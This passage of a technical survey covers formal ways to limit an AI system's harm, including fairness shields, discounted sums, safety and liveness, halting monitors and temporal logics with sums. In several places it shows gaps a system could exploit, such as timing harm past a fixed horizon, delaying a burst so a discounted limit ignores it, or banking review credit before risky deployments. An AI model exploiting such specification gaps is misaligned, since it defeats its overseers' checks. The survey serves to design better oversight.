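Later work adds randomness. *Stochastic Window Mean-Payoff Games* (2023) covers environments that are partly random and partly hostile, and *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025) covers how to maximize the expected result among policies with a worst-case guarantee. Gaba combines two limits, a modest one that every run must meet and a stricter one that a run must meet with high probability.

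In one of Gaba's examples, a system can settle for an average payoff of 1 or try a risky move that may lead to an average of 5. Each failed attempt produces a bad window. A policy that keeps trying succeeds with probability 1, but it violates the worst-case limit in the one conceivable run where every attempt fails. If the policy stops after N attempts, it meets the worst-case limit in every run, and with a large enough N it reaches the higher payoff with probability as close to 1 as the designer wants. For a fixed window length, Gaba's algorithms decide in polynomial time whether such policies exist, but the memory needed to count the attempts can grow exponentially with the number of states.

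### Fairness shields

An acceptance rate is also an average, so a lender or employer that promises two groups equal rates in the long run may treat one of them badly for a long time. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) proposes a program, called a *shield*, that enforces fairness over a fixed number of decisions. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, an AI classifier's recommendation and a penalty for overruling it, and then makes the final decision.

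One fairness measure is demographic parity, the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates. The shield must keep this difference at or below a threshold κ after T decisions in every run, at the lowest expected cost of intervention. An algorithm computes the shield backwards from the last decision. It assigns infinite cost to an unfair final result and zero to a fair one, then finds the choice with the lowest expected cost at each earlier point. The choice depends only on four counts, the number of applicants and the number of accepted applicants so far in each group. This is state augmentation with four numbers in place of a remaining budget, and it keeps the computation polynomial in T.

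Cano and colleagues tested the shields on four standard datasets about income, criminal reoffending, credit and bank marketing. Without a shield, the classifiers exceeded the limit for demographic parity in 44 percent of cases over 100 decisions. For equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who qualify, they exceeded it in 65 percent of cases over 75 decisions. With a shield, they never exceeded the limit for either measure. The loss of accuracy was small for demographic parity, staying below 9 percent with κ = 0.1. For equal opportunity, it exceeded 50 percent on the credit data, although the paper describes the loss as small in most cases.

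A system that runs for years needs fairness at the end of every period, counted from the beginning. The obvious method is to restart the same shield each period, but fair periods can add up to an unfair whole. Suppose each period has 50 applicants:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 0 of 1 accepted | 0 of 49 accepted |
| Period 2 | 49 of 49 accepted | 1 of 1 accepted |
| Both periods | 49 of 50 accepted | 1 of 50 accepted |

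Within each period the two acceptance rates are equal, yet over both periods they are 98 percent and 2 percent.

Cano and colleagues prove that fairness in each period carries over to the long run if equal numbers from both groups apply in every period. It also carries over if both groups' acceptance rates stay within the same narrow band in every period, because a group's overall rate is a weighted average of its rates in each period. To guarantee a band of width 0.1, the shield needs at least ten applicants from each group per period.

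A third method recomputes the shield at the start of each period from the counts so far. In simulations with ten periods of 50 decisions, this version was fair in every run. The restarted shield was fair in 96 percent of runs for demographic parity and in all runs for equal opportunity, even though no run had groups of equal size in every period. The version with a fixed band was fair in only 83 percent of runs for demographic parity and 56 percent for equal opportunity, because it stops intervening when too few people from one group apply. These results assume that past decisions do not change who applies later. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) conjectures that no finite computation can find the least intrusive shield for repeating periods.

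Counting from the beginning has the same weakness as any running average. Suppose each group has had 5,000 applicants and a 50 percent acceptance rate. If the system then accepts all of the next 25 applicants from group a and rejects all of the next 25 from group b, the overall rates differ by only about half a percentage point. A limit on the difference within each period would catch this, so a careful designer would enforce both that limit and the overall one.

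Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, criticise the earlier shields for switching abruptly between doing nothing and taking full control, and for giving no guarantee about the average's long-run limit. The word "energy" comes from physics and is unrelated to energy objectives. Their shield has one target range for the running average after an initial period and a narrower one for its limit. It overrules decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the average moves away from a chosen value. They prove that the probability of leaving the first range falls exponentially, and they give conditions under which the average converges to the narrower one.

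The limit lies between the classifier's own rate and the shield's target. Suppose a classifier would choose company A's advertisement over company B's 80 percent of the time, and the shield overrules a choice of A with probability 3.75(μ − 0.5)² whenever A's share μ is above one half. The share then settles where 0.8 · (1 − 3.75(μ − 0.5)²) = μ, at about 0.69. A steeper function brings the share closer to 0.5 but requires more interventions. The full guarantees apply when the classifier's probabilities stay fixed, and they weaken if its operator retrains it.

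## Discounted sums and distant harm

A long-run average ignores any finite beginning of a run, whereas a discounted sum gives the beginning most of the weight. It multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and adds up the results:

D = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³c₃ + …

The most popular formulation in the survey by Wachi and colleagues limits the expected value of the discounted sum. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a crate the warehouse robot breaks now counts as 1, one it breaks in 100 steps counts as 0.37, and one it breaks in 1,000 steps counts as 0.00004.

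The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the *effective horizon*. For γ = 0.99 this is 100 steps, but that is only a rough guide, since the first 100 steps carry 63 percent of the total weight and the first 500 carry 99 percent.

Discounting can also describe a system that may stop at any time. Suppose the run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, whatever has happened so far. Step t then takes place with probability γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted harm before the run ends equals D. With γ = 0.99, the robot would have a 1 percent chance of being scrapped after every step and would last 100 steps on average. That is a poor description of a robot whose owner plans to use it for a million steps. This model also fails for a system that can influence when it stops.

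The table gives the discounted sums of the test runs for γ = 0.99 and compares them with a limit of 1.

| Test run | Discounted sum | Limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | passes |
| Early burst | about 100 | fails |
| Late burst | about 2 × 10⁻⁴² | passes |
| Thinning | about 9.3 | fails |
| Rare harm | 1 on average | passes on average, but about 4.5 percent of runs exceed it |

The two bursts do the same harm, but the late one adds almost nothing to the discounted sum. Thinning fails only because of its early steps. It would pass if it started 223 steps later, even though its total harm grows without limit.

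The late burst still passes if we raise the discount factor to γ = 0.999. The effective horizon is then 1,000 steps, and the burst's discounted sum is about 0.03, far below the limit of 1. The steady run does only 0.01 units of harm per step, but its sum is now 10, so the limit rejects it while accepting a run that does a thousand units in a row.

### How long a delay hides a harm

If a burst of 1,000 harmful steps starts at step d, its discounted sum is

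γᵈ(1 + γ + … + γ⁹⁹⁹) = γᵈ(1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − γ),

which for γ = 0.99 is about 99.996 · 0.99ᵈ. This is at most 1 when d ≥ ln(99.996)/ln(1/0.99) ≈ 458.2, so the burst passes once it starts 459 steps late. With γ = 0.999, the necessary delay is 6,447 steps.

Even if the burst never ends, with one unit of harm at every step from step 459 onwards, its discounted sum is only 0.99. The extra delay needed to offset greater harm grows only with the logarithm of the harm. If each step of the burst did ten times as much damage, about 229 more steps of delay would offset the increase, and for a million times as much damage, about 1,375 more steps would be enough.

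A monitor for the discounted limit shows why this happens. It tracks an allowance g, the discounted harm that the rest of the run may still do. The allowance starts at the limit L, and after a step that does harm c, the monitor replaces it with (g − c)/γ. *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity and calls it the *gap value*. With γ = 0.99, the allowance grows by about 1 percent at each harmless step. After 459 harmless steps, an allowance of 1 has grown to just over 100, enough for one unit of harm at every later step. If no step can do more than one unit of harm, the monitor can already report that the run satisfies the limit, whatever the system does next.

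At each step, the steady run uses exactly as much of its allowance as dividing by the discount factor restores. Since (1 − 0.01)/0.99 = 1, the allowance never changes and the monitor never reaches a verdict. For any run whose discounted sum differs from the limit, even slightly, the monitor can reach a verdict after some finite prefix.

### Why researchers discount

If the harm at each step is at most M and the discount factor γ is less than 1, the discounted sum over an infinite run is at most M/(1 − γ). A designer can therefore compare two systems even when their undiscounted totals both grow without bound.

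A finite prefix is also enough to approximate the value. The sum over a whole run equals the sum over its first n steps plus γⁿ times the sum over the rest, so the rest can contribute at most γⁿM/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1, the first 1,000 steps determine the sum to within 0.0043.

The same split makes dynamic programming work. Let V(s) be the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation

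V(s) = minₐ [c(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. An algorithm can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and the resulting policy needs to know only the current state.

This works for expected sums. But Bertrand and colleagues point out that a designer can't use such equations on the original states to limit the probability that a run's sum exceeds a threshold.

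De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003), in *Discounting the future in systems theory*, add that discounted values are robust, meaning that small changes to a model change them only slightly. Suppose a harmless robot acquires a one-in-a-million chance per step of a fault that makes it do one unit of harm at every step from then on. Its long-run average harm jumps from 0 to 1, because the fault will eventually occur. Its expected discounted sum with γ = 0.99 rises only from 0 to about 0.01. This stability may be useful to an engineer whose probabilities are imprecise, but here it means that the discounted sum barely reflects a permanent fault.

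### Discounted temporal logics

Discounting can also refine the temporal operators. *Model checking discounted temporal properties* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2005) defines a logic in which a formula has a value between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and later events affect that value less. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" the higher. "Eventually" takes the highest discounted value along a run and "always" the lowest, while another operator averages the values along the run. The paper gives two ways of evaluating formulas, with model-checking algorithms for both. The two ways agree without discounting but can differ with it.

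*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) adds discounted operators to linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard logic of "always", "eventually" and "until", and keeps the ordinary ones. If the robot first reaches its charger at step i, the discounted formula "eventually at the charger" has the value γⁱ. With γ = 0.99, this is 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.37 after 100. If the first harm comes at step i, the discounted formula "always harmless" has the value 1 − γⁱ, which is 0 for the early burst and almost exactly 1 for the late one. A single broken crate at step 10,000 gives the same value as the whole late burst, because these operators take best and worst values and do not add up harms.

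The logic is more useful for harm when the discounting starts from an event. A designer can combine an ordinary "always" with a discounted "eventually" to express that whenever a crate falls, someone cleans up soon afterward. With γ = 0.99, a value of at least 0.5 means that someone cleans up within 68 steps of each fall, no matter how late in the run it happens.

Almagor and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide whether every run of a finite model gives a formula at least a value v. For exponential discounts such as γᵗ, this is no harder than model checking for ordinary LTL. The algorithm works because a discounted event can't reach the value v once its weight has fallen below v. With γ = 0.99 and v = 0.01, the algorithm can stop tracking the delay after 458 steps from the starting point.

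Adding one operator that averages the values of two formulas makes model checking undecidable. Suppose a run contains i letters a followed by j letters b. Discounted formulas can turn these two lengths into the values γⁱ and γʲ, and the averaging operator can combine them into

½ − |γⁱ − γʲ|/2,

which equals ½ only if i = j. The logic can then test whether two numbers of any size are equal, which is enough to describe a machine with two counters. No algorithm can decide in every case whether such a machine halts. Multiplying a formula's value by a constant causes no such problem. Nor does averaging always do so, since Almagor and colleagues note that model checking with discounting and averages takes only polynomial time in the less expressive logic of de Alfaro and colleagues.

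*Discounted Duration Calculus* (2016) later extended discounting to how long a condition lasts, and proved that model checking is decidable for part of its logic. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) extended discounting to several interacting agents.

### Open problems on discounted-sum automata

A *discounted-sum automaton* is a finite-state machine that reads a sequence of events and assigns a weight to each transition. It is nondeterministic if the same sequence allows several runs. For example, a log may not record whether a fallen crate was full or empty, so the automaton allows a run for each case and takes the higher discounted sum.

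*QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) lists what is known about these automata. Deciding whether any sequence reaches a given value takes polynomial time, and this is enough to check whether a modelled system can ever reach a certain level of discounted harm. *Universality* means that every sequence reaches the value, and *inclusion* means that one automaton never gives a higher value than a second. A designer could use inclusion to check that a new controller never does more discounted harm than the old one on the same orders. Both properties can be decided in polynomial time for deterministic automata, and for inclusion only the second automaton has to be deterministic. For nondeterministic automata, nobody knows whether an algorithm exists for either.

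Much of the difficulty comes from the *target discounted-sum problem*, which is the problem of deciding whether some infinite sequence of given weights has a discounted sum of exactly t. Boker and Henzinger (2025), in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, a corrected and expanded version of a 2015 paper, prove that if this problem is undecidable, then so are universality and inclusion over infinite sequences. They solve it for two weights when γ is at least ½, because every number between the lowest and highest sums is then also a sum. With weights 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, for example, every number from 0 to 100 is the sum of some sequence. This solution can fail when a system can't produce every sequence, as is usual in realistic models.

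They also solve it when 1/γ is a whole number, even with such restrictions. With γ = ½ and whole-number costs, the gap values that matter are all multiples of one fraction within a bounded range, so a finite automaton can store them. With γ = 0.99, each step divides by 99 and can keep producing new fractions. Finite automata that compare discounted sums with every rational threshold exist only if 1/γ is a whole number. The largest such discount factor is ½, whose effective horizon of two steps is too short to be of much use for limiting harm.

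*The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026) describes the original problem as still open in September 2026, but shows how to compute the probability that a Markov chain, a random system with no choices to make, hits the target exactly. This closes a gap in the usual method for estimating the probability that a run exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and a robot has a 30 percent chance of following the steady run, whose discounted sum is exactly 1. However many steps the algorithm examines, it cannot determine whether this run will exceed the limit, so its estimate stays uncertain by 30 percentage points. Computing the probability of an exact hit separately removes this uncertainty.

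Choosing a policy is harder. An exact algorithm for questions such as whether any policy can keep the discounted harm within the limit with probability 0.95 would also have to solve the target problem. A close approximation would be enough for most safety purposes, so these open problems are a less serious weakness than the little weight that discounted limits give to late harm.

### Two possible repairs

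One repair is to let γ approach 1. If the limit stays fixed and costs are never negative, the discounted sum approaches the ordinary total, and the limit becomes a budget again. An owner who wants the robot to keep working would have to raise the limit in proportion to the effective horizon, which amounts to limiting (1 − γ)D. As γ approaches 1, this approaches the long-run average whenever that average exists, so the repair has the same gaps for bursts and thinning as a limit on the average. Stopping at some γ below 1 only postpones the point after which harm counts for little. With γ = 0.9999, the discounted sum of the late burst is about 350, but if the same burst starts at step 100,000, the sum is only 0.04.

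The other repair is to require the limit from every starting step i:

cᵢ + γcᵢ₊₁ + γ²cᵢ₊₂ + … ≤ L for every i.

With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, both bursts now fail, because each has a discounted sum of about 100 when counted from its first harmful step. A monitor still divides the remaining allowance by γ after each step, but now caps the result at L. Harmless steps can restore allowance the robot has used, but they can't build up extra for a later burst. In the late burst, the first harmful step uses up the allowance and the second sets off the alarm.

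The steady run still passes, since its discounted sum is 1 from every starting step. The condition limits the total harm in any n consecutive steps to L(1 + (1 − γ)(n − 1)). For L = 1 and a million steps, the limit is about 10,001 units, and the steady run causes 10,000. The repair therefore works much like the direct window condition on averages. A looser limit of L = 10 would also allow thinning.

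### Convenience and the importance of later harm

De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar justify discounting partly by saying that a potential bug in the far future is less troubling than one today. That can be true because engineers may find the bug, or the owner may retire the system, before it causes harm. Both possibilities make the harm less likely, so a designer can put them into the model as chances of repair or shutdown and check whether the numbers are realistic.

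A discounted sum gives harm less weight the later it happens, but a person whom a robot injures at step 10,000 is hurt as badly as one it injures at step 0. If a step lasts one second and the discount factor γ is 0.99, an injury twelve minutes from now counts for less than a thousandth of an injury now. Hardly anyone would defend that as an ethical judgment. The weighting even depends on an engineering detail, the length of a step. With the same γ, a controller that takes ten steps per second has an effective horizon of 10 seconds instead of 100.

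A designer can keep the mathematical advantages of discounting without discounting harm. The robot's planner can discount the value of future deliveries while the state includes an undiscounted budget for damage, so that a crate broken at step 10,000 uses as much of the budget as one broken at the start.

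## What a finite record can refute

Another advantage of a damage budget over a limit on the long-run average is that an observer can prove the robot has broken it. If the warehouse robot has a budget of 100 and its log shows 101 units of damage, it has broken the budget whatever it does next. An observer can't prove from any finite log that the robot's long-run average is too high. The budget is a safety property, and the limit on the average is a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions of both terms that researchers still use.

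### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider treat a property as a set of infinite runs. (A run that ends counts as one that repeats its last state forever.)

- P is a *safety property* if every run that violates P has a prefix after which every possible continuation violates P.
- P is a *liveness property* if every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies P.

A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable step, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the trivial one that every run satisfies.

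Many properties are of neither kind. "The brakes stay on until the loading door is shut" combines a safety property (the brakes never release before the door shuts) with a liveness property (the door eventually shuts). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P splits in this way. Their proof uses topology, but the idea fits into four steps:

1. Let S be the set of runs whose every prefix can still be continued into a run in P. S contains P. It is a safety property, because a run outside S has a prefix that rules out P, and every other run with that prefix is outside S too.
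2. Let L contain all runs in P and all runs outside S.
3. The only runs in both S and L are those in P, so P is the intersection of the two.
4. L is a liveness property. If a prefix can be continued into P, that continuation is in L. If it can't, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

The safety part S of a property P contains everything about P that a finite record can refute. Suppose a robot's owner wants total damage of at most 100 and a long-run average of at least one delivery per 100 steps. The damage limit is the safety part, and the delivery average is the liveness part. The owner needs both, because a robot that never moves stays within the damage limit. Doing nothing satisfies many other safety properties too. Lamport's *Session 9 Liveness* gives the example of programs that must never use a shared resource at the same time, a rule they satisfy if none of them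 ever uses it.

A designer can also split a property badly. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as the system has at least two states. For example, one requirement could be that the robot stays within its budget or eventually stops doing harm permanently, and the other that it stays within its budget or from some point on does harm at every step. A run can satisfy both only by staying within the budget, so a log that shows the robot exceeding it refutes the combination. But no log refutes either requirement alone, so a monitor that checks them separately would never raise an alarm.

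### Sorting the cumulative limits

Suppose the harm done at each step lies between 0 and M, and that after any step the robot could go on to do either no harm or the maximum harm at every later step.

When costs are nonnegative, a run whose total cost exceeds a budget B passes B at some step, and later steps can't bring the total back down. Staying within a budget is therefore a safety property. If costs can be negative, "the running total never exceeds B" is still a safety property, because later steps can't undo a violation. "The final total is at most B" is not, because later negative costs may bring the total back down. Energy objectives with a fixed starting credit are also safety properties, but "some finite credit is enough" is not, since a robot that has lost a lot of energy may never lose any more.

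"The total harm is finite" is a liveness property, because the total is finite after any prefix and stays finite if the robot does no more harm. The steady and thinning runs both violate this property, but no finite prefix of either run is enough to establish the violation. The property is equivalent to "the total is at most 1, or at most 2, or at most 3, and so on". Each of these budgets is a safety property, but their infinite disjunction is not.

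The long-run average is prefix independent, so after any prefix it could still turn out to be 0 or M. No prefix can therefore refute or confirm that the average stays within a bound between 0 and M.

A limit on a discounted sum is a safety property too. The remaining steps can add only a shrinking amount, so a prefix gives upper and lower bounds on the final sum. A monitor can therefore also confirm that a run complies, unless the final sum equals the limit exactly.

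| Requirement | Can a prefix refute it? | Can a prefix confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost at most B | yes | no |
| Total cost finite | no | no |
| Long-run average at most ξ | no | no |
| Discounted sum at most L | yes | yes, unless the sum is exactly L |
| Good average in every window from step 0 | yes | no |
| Good average in every window from some step on | no | no |

Limits on expected cost don't appear in the table because they apply to a policy's whole distribution of runs. When harm is rare, a single run, with or without an accident, doesn't show whether the expected cost per step is 0.01.

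### The values still possible

Boker, Henzinger and colleagues extend the classification from yes-or-no properties to quantities in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023). They imagine a "ghost monitor" that tracks, at each step of a run, which final values are still possible. It rejects the hypothesis "the value is at least v" once no continuation can reach v.

Write Φ(w) for the value of a run w, and uw′ for a prefix u followed by a continuation w′. A quantity Φ is *safe* if the monitor eventually rejects every wrong hypothesis of the form "at least v":

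if Φ(w) < v, then some prefix u of w has sup Φ(uw′) < v,

where sup is the least upper bound over all continuations w′. It is *co-safe* if the monitor eventually rejects every wrong hypothesis of the form "at most v". It is *live* if, in every run whose value is below the maximum, some wrong "at least v" hypothesis survives forever.

Response times illustrate all three. The shortest response time is safe, because once a server has answered one request in three seconds, the shortest can't be more than three. The longest response time is co-safe, because one request that waits for ten seconds refutes "at most nine". The average response time is live, and it is also live with the order of values reversed, because every average from zero to infinity stays possible after any prefix.

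These definitions treat larger values as better, which suits payoffs. A limit on harm has the form "at most v", so co-safety is the relevant property for harm. Total harm is co-safe, which matches the result that every budget is a safety property. If a designer instead reverses the order of values, as Boker and colleagues do with the longest response time, total harm counts as safe.

The *safety closure* of Φ is the quantity that the monitor can actually track:

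SafetyCl(Φ)(w) = inf over prefixes u of w of sup Φ(uw′).

As the run goes on, the highest value still possible can only fall, and the closure is the limit of that value. The closure is the smallest safe quantity that is never below Φ, and Φ is safe exactly when it equals its closure. For harm, the counterpart is the limit of the lowest harm still possible, which can only rise. This limit equals the total when applied to total harm, but for long-run average harm it is 0 on every run, even the steady run with an average of 0.01, because the robot could always stop doing harm.

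As in Bollig's example, a monitor can refute more with a model that excludes some continuations. In *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK*, Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) model a device whose highest possible long-run power use is 6 units per step. If it always runs in low-power mode, its true average is 2 and its safety closure is 4, so some finite record rules out an average of 6, but none rules out 4. Similarly, if a robot with a damaged arm will, according to the model, do at least 0.5 units of harm per step from then on, the monitor can conclude as soon as the damage occurs that the robot's average harm will exceed a limit of 0.01.

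Boker and colleagues also explain why discounted sums can be approximated from both sides. They call a quantity *discounting* if, for every margin ε, there is a number n such that after any n steps, all values still possible lie within ε of one another. They prove that a quantity is discounting exactly when it is both safe and co-safe, provided that its values lie on an ordered scale with a suitable notion of distance and the system has finitely many possible observations per step.

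By the theorem, any measure that a monitor can determine ever more closely from finite records must give late events less and less influence, whether or not it uses the factor γᵗ. The theorem doesn't apply to total harm, because a monitor can only bound it from below. Total harm is still the better measure for limiting harm, since a monitor has to detect violations but doesn't have to certify that none will ever occur.

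### Automatic checks with QuAK

Whether a finite record can refute a specification may not be obvious when the specification is a large automaton. Boker and colleagues determine how hard it is to find out. Their main results for nondeterministic automata are:

| Task | Long-run average | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Construct the safety closure | polynomial time | nothing to do |
| Decide whether it is safe | at most exponential memory, and PSPACE-hard | always safe |
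| Decide whether it is live | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE-complete problems need only a polynomial amount of memory, but all known algorithms for them can take exponential time. For deterministic automata, every task in the table takes polynomial time.

An average is safe if its automaton matches its safety closure. No algorithm can decide for every pair of average automata whether the two match, but the closure has a special form, which Boker and colleagues use to reduce the problem to the simpler task of checking whether an automaton gives every sequence the same value.

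These results don't fully cover specifications that measure harm. They apply to automata that assign each sequence the highest value among its runs. A cautious designer measuring harm also wants the highest value, but needs to know whether the automaton is co-safe, which Boker and colleagues leave open. The designer can avoid this question by writing a deterministic specification.

The software tool QuAK implements the checks for averages and several simpler quantities, but not for discounted sums. It also implements a working version of the ghost monitor for deterministic automata. Before the run, the monitor computes the highest and lowest values achievable from each state. During the run, it only tracks the current state and looks up that state's two values.

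In tests from 2024, Chalupa and colleagues ran the same-value check on 1,000 random average automata with up to 100 states. Many checks exceeded the 100-second time limit. Those that finished involved either deterministic automata or an easily found counterexample. The safety check for averages depends on the same-value check, so deterministic specifications are the practical choice here too.

Monitoring was easier. Chalupa and colleagues used QuAK to measure how abruptly a simulated drone changed its acceleration, with an automaton of 441 states and almost 200,000 transitions. The running average was 12.8 on an erratic flight and 0.15 on a smoothed version of the same path, which used about two thirds less energy. These figures are averages over only three simulations. A running average can therefore be informative about a finished flight, although it can't refute a claim about the long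 run.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

In 2000, Schneider applied the classification to enforcement. He showed that monitors that watch a run and can only halt it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has to decide from the prefix alone, so if it halts one run after a certain prefix, it halts every run that begins with that prefix. Every run it rejects therefore has a prefix that no accepted run shares, which is the definition of a safety property. OpenAI's trajectory monitor, which can pause a session, has the same limit as long as pausing is all it does.

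A monitor cannot enforce every safety property by halting the robot. "The robot never blocks the fire exit for more than a minute" is a safety property, but halting the robot in front of the exit causes the violation. To enforce a budget, the monitor has to halt the robot before any step that could exceed the budget, as in state augmentation.

A halting monitor can't enforce a limit on the long-run average exactly, but it can enforce a stricter safety property. Suppose it halts the robot as soon as the total harm after n steps exceeds 100 + 0.01n, and a halted robot does no further harm. If the monitor never intervenes, the average after n steps is at most 0.01 + 100/n, which tends to 0.01. If it does intervene, the long-run average is 0. The limit of 0.01 holds in both cases, but the monitor also halts some runs that would have complied with it anyway. For instance, it stops the early burst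 after 102 steps, although that run's long-run average would have been 0. For an owner who cares about total harm, the stricter property is better than the original limit.

Monitors that can replace actions are more powerful. For example, a monitor that can drive the robot to its charger can enforce "the robot gets back to its charger", provided the route is clear. The fairness shields of Cano and colleagues also replace actions, by overruling individual decisions. The shields' guarantees about long-run averages depend on assumptions about the classifier, not on evidence from a finite record.

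### Fixed horizons

The usual way to make a long-run requirement refutable is to apply it only to the first N steps. "The robot gets back to its charger" becomes "the robot gets back to its charger within 500 steps", and a limit on the long-run average becomes a limit on the average over N steps. After N steps, the record is enough to determine whether the requirement was met. In the terms of Boker and colleagues, a fixed horizon is an extreme form of discounting in which steps after N have no weight.

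The results for a limit of 0.01 on the average over the first N steps depend heavily on N, as the table shows.

| Test run | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | passes | passes |
| Early burst | fails | passes |
| Late burst | passes | passes |
| Thinning | passes | passes |
| Rare harm | passes in about 74 percent of runs | passes in about 53 percent of runs |

With N = 10,000, the late burst passes because it begins at step 10,000, the first step that the limit doesn't cover. A system with access to N could time its harm in the same way. With the longer horizon, the limit covers the late burst but permits 10,000 units of harm in total, ten times as much as the burst causes, so the late burst still passes and the early burst now does too. A designer who extends the horizon to catch late harm should not raise the permitted total in proportion. But if the total stays fixed,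 the limit is a budget, which a finite record can refute without any horizon.

Longer horizons also make verification take more time and memory. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Extending QuAK with Nested Quantitative Automata*, added support for quantities such as average response time, for which ordinary automata with finitely many weights are not enough. The extended tool starts a small counting automaton for each request and combines the counts. In one series of tests, the specification rejected any run in which more than n requests were waiting or one had waited longer than k steps. With n = 4, checking the worst response time took 0.3 seconds for k = 128 and 6.3 seconds for k = 512. Checking the average response time was much harder. With n = 7, it took 4.3 seconds for k = 8 and 284 seconds for k = 10, and with n = 8 and k = 10 it ran out of memory at 30 gigabytes.

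The deadline in these tests applies to every request, however late in the run it arrives. Many liveness properties allow such a deadline, and it is usually preferable to a single horizon counted from the start, which ignores the rest of the run. For example, a robot that must return to its charger within 500 steps of every low-battery warning must do so in its tenth year as well as its first.

A single horizon is adequate if the run ends at N, as in the limited deployments that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. If the owner switches the robot off after 10,000 steps, the late burst can't happen in that period. The next period needs its own check, which must include harm from earlier periods. If the owner leaves the robot running because its first 10,000 steps were harmless, the specification places no limit on what the robot does next.

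## Temporal logics with sums and averages, and where verification becomes undecidable

Some limits should apply only when a particular event occurs. Suppose a software agent edits code, reviews its edits and deploys the result. Each edit adds 3 units to its risk score and each review subtracts 2. The owner wants the accumulated risk to be below 10 whenever the agent deploys code. This rule needs temporal operators and sums in the same formula. Temporal operators such as "always" and "eventually" can pick out the deployments but can't add up the risk. A budget of 10 applies at every step, so it would forbid four edits in a row even if enough reviews followed before the deployment.

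In *Temporal Specifications with Accumulative Values* (2014), which extends a 2011 conference paper, Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues add sums and averages to temporal logics and determine which of the resulting logics an algorithm can still check. Their models have finitely many states and a list of possible transitions, without probabilities. Each state has facts that are true or false there, such as "deploying", and numbers, such as the change in risk. Ordinary facts can encode these numbers, because a finite model contains only finitely many of them. Totals are harder to handle because they can grow without bound over a run.

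### Assertions about totals and averages

Sum(v) is the total of a quantity v from the start of the run up to the current step, and Avg(v) is the average over the same steps. A *prefix assertion* compares one of these with a constant or with another total, as in Sum(u) ≥ 2 · Sum(v) + 5. A single comparison cannot mix sums with averages.

These assertions can appear inside *branching-time* formulas, which describe all the runs that are possible from a state:

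- EF φ means that some run reaches a state where φ holds.
- AG φ means that φ holds at every step of every run.
- EX φ and AX φ mean that φ holds at the next step of some run or of every run.
- EG φ means that φ holds at every step of some run.
- E(φ U ψ) means that on some run φ holds until ψ does.

The deployment rule, AG(deploy → Sum(risk) < 10), limits total risk only when the agent deploys. Because reviews subtract from the total, the agent can build up credit. If it reviews 100 times before making any edits, its total is −200. It can then make 69 edits without another review and deploy with a total of 7.

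An example from Boker and colleagues is AG(Avg(correct) ≥ 0.95 ∧ Sum(energy) ≥ 0), which requires a system never to run out of energy and to keep its share of correct outputs at or above 95 percent. The second requirement is strict at first, since one error among the first 19 outputs violates it. After a million correct outputs, however, the system may produce 52,631 wrong ones in a row. A similar rule for harm, AG(Avg(cost) ≤ 0.01), gives these results on the test runs:

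| Test run | Average so far always at most 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Steady | passes |
| Early burst | fails at step 0 |
| Late burst | fails at step 10,101 |
| Thinning | fails at step 0 |
| Rare harm | fails with probability 1 |

This is stricter than a limit on the long-run average, which all five runs satisfy. But the late burst would pass if it followed 99,000 harmless steps instead of 10,000.

*Controlled accumulation* counts only the steps that match a given pattern. For example, a designer can limit the average wait between a request and its grant, which is the number of steps spent waiting divided by the number of requests. If three requests wait 2, 3 and 7 steps, the average is 4. Boker and colleagues turn this average back into a sum. To enforce a limit of 4, the model adds 1 for each step of waiting and subtracts 4 for each request, and the total must not exceed zero. A small automaton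 in the model tracks whether a request is pending. Like any limit on an average, this one allows a few long waits if most are short. If 99 requests wait one step each, the hundredth may wait 301 steps.

Controlled averages may appear only in comparisons with a constant. If a formula could compare two of them, it could express multiplication, for instance by requiring that z/x = y. Formulas could then express any problem in the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition and multiplication, and no algorithm can decide all such problems.

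### What an algorithm can check

For prefix assertions, model checking is decidable if the formula uses only EX, EF, AX and AG, along with "and", "or" and "not". The algorithm relies on the fact that a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. To check the deployment rule, it looks for a run that reaches a deployment with a score of at least 10. If the agent can edit and review in any order, a run with x edits and y reviews has a score of 3x − 2y, so the question is whether

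3x − 2y ≥ 10

has a solution in whole numbers x, y ≥ 0. One solution is x = 4 and y = 0, so four edits without a review violate the rule. Suppose the owner changes the workflow so that two reviews must follow every edit before the agent can do anything else. At a deployment, y then equals 2x and the score is −x, so the inequality has no solution and the rule holds.

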